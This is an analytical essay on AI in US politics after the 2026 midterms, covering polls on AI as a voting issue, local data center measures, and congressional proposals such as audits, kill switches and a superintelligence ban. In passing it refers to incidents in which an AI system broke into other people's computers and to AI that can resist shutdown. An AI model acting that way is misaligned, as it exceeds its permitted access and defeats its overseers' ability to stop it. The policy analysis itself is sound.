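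The polls support Hashim's view. When The New York Times and Siena asked voters in October which issue mattered most to their vote, the economy came first and less than 0.5% named AI or data centers. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% called AI the country's most important problem. *Big Tech goes down with GOP*, by McHugh, Sutton and colleagues, quotes a Republican consultant who named the war with Iran and its effects at home as top factors.

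These numbers are compatible with the NBC exit poll, in which most voters called AI and data centers a major factor, because a voter can name any number of major factors but only one most important issue. Hashim and colleagues suggest what seems the most likely explanation, that AI fed into worries about jobs, electricity bills and corruption, which did move votes.

Many more voters dislike AI than treat it as a voting issue. Two-thirds of voters in the exit poll said that AI would do society more harm than good. Forty-three cities voted to restrict data centers, although the Cato Institute's *Three Things the Midterm Election Tells Us About AI* points out that 21 of the successful measures were in Ohio and that some only changed zoning or approval rules. People can also oppose a data center because of its noise or its effect on electricity prices, so these votes are little evidence of concern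 about AI takeover.

The risk of AI takeover did come up in the campaign. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning of human extinction. Senator Jon Ossoff of Georgia used the risk in his victory speech to attack "tech titans" who build bunkers while warning about their own products.

Carson argues that a small group of intense voters can matter as much as a majority with weak opinions, as has happened on guns and abortion. That is possible, but fewer than one voter in 200 is a very small group. The Democrats would almost certainly have won both houses even without the advocates and their super PACs.

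### What Congress considered in the autumn

The summer's incidents led to many federal bills but no agreement. In September the Senate Commerce Committee was holding bipartisan talks on an AI law. Gold and Wu (2026), in *AI risk warnings belie lack of consensus in Congress*, reported that OpenAI was the most supportive lab, while Anthropic, Democrats and safety groups feared that the result would let the industry police itself.

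Preemption was again an obstacle. The FRONTIER Act, by the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan, would have overridden some state laws. Hashim and Irwin (2026), in *Democrats prepare to battle over AI regulation*, reported that many Democrats considered it a nonstarter for that reason. Safety groups' opposition may have strengthened Democrats' resistance. But Democrats expected to control Congress in January, so they had little reason to accept a weak compromise in October anyway.

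Democrats offered alternatives. Senator Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Commerce Committee, called for enforceable safety standards, independent audits before release and mandatory incident reports. Representatives Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs described a plan for a federal agency with emergency power to shut models down. Brett Guthrie, the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee, also said he supported a kill switch for models that "go rogue". Trahan published a separate draft that would make developers liable for some harms.

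Several of these ideas had been in SB 1047, but members of Congress may not have copied them from it. Audits and off switches are obvious responses to an AI system that breaks into other people's computers, and the incidents would probably have led to some proposals of this kind even without the bill. Still, advocates had spent two years turning the ideas into legal text and learning how opponents would object.

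The most radical proposal came from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar. Their bill would permanently ban AI systems that surpass human thinking and can resist being shut down. It would also halt advanced AI development until a new federal regulator had written safety rules. In a poll of more than 1,300 likely voters by Data for Progress, a progressive firm, 68% supported the proposal and 25% opposed it, Common Dreams reported. Among Republicans, 63% supported it.

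Support that broad is surprising for a measure that would stop one of the country's largest industries. The support would probably fall once opponents began advertising about lost jobs and Chinese competition. Since so few voters rank AI as their top issue, most of the 68% are unlikely to punish a representative who votes against the measure.

Safety advocates can claim more credit for this bill than for most others, since the Future of Life Institute and ControlAI had campaigned for a ban on superintelligence well before Sanders and Casar proposed one. But Sanders himself cited warnings from "the very people building this technology", meaning researchers at Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, some of whom had just resigned. They weren't speaking for their companies, but their inside knowledge made them more useful to him than an outside campaigner with the same message.

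#### Prospects for the new Congress

WilmerHale and Hashim disagree more about what comes next than about the election. WilmerHale told its clients to expect hearings, subpoenas, enforcement by state attorneys general and many federal bills, and thought broad preemption unlikely. It didn't predict a strong federal law. Hashim expected one within the first few months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval of the most powerful models.

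A law firm that sells compliance advice has a reason to emphasize everything a company might need to prepare for, but its forecast is the safer one. With 55 Senate seats, and if every Democrat voted together, the Democrats would need five Republican senators to overcome a filibuster, and 12 Republicans in the Senate and 34 in the House to override a veto. In *Will Democrats splinter on AI?*, Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) expected the party to divide because its winning candidates had little in common on AI.

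Hashim thinks Trump might sign a strong bill, because he hates losing and the labs are softening their opposition. The labs' position could matter a great deal, because in May a few technology executives persuaded Trump by phone to cancel a voluntary review of up to 90 days. They would have much more reason to object to a mandatory one.
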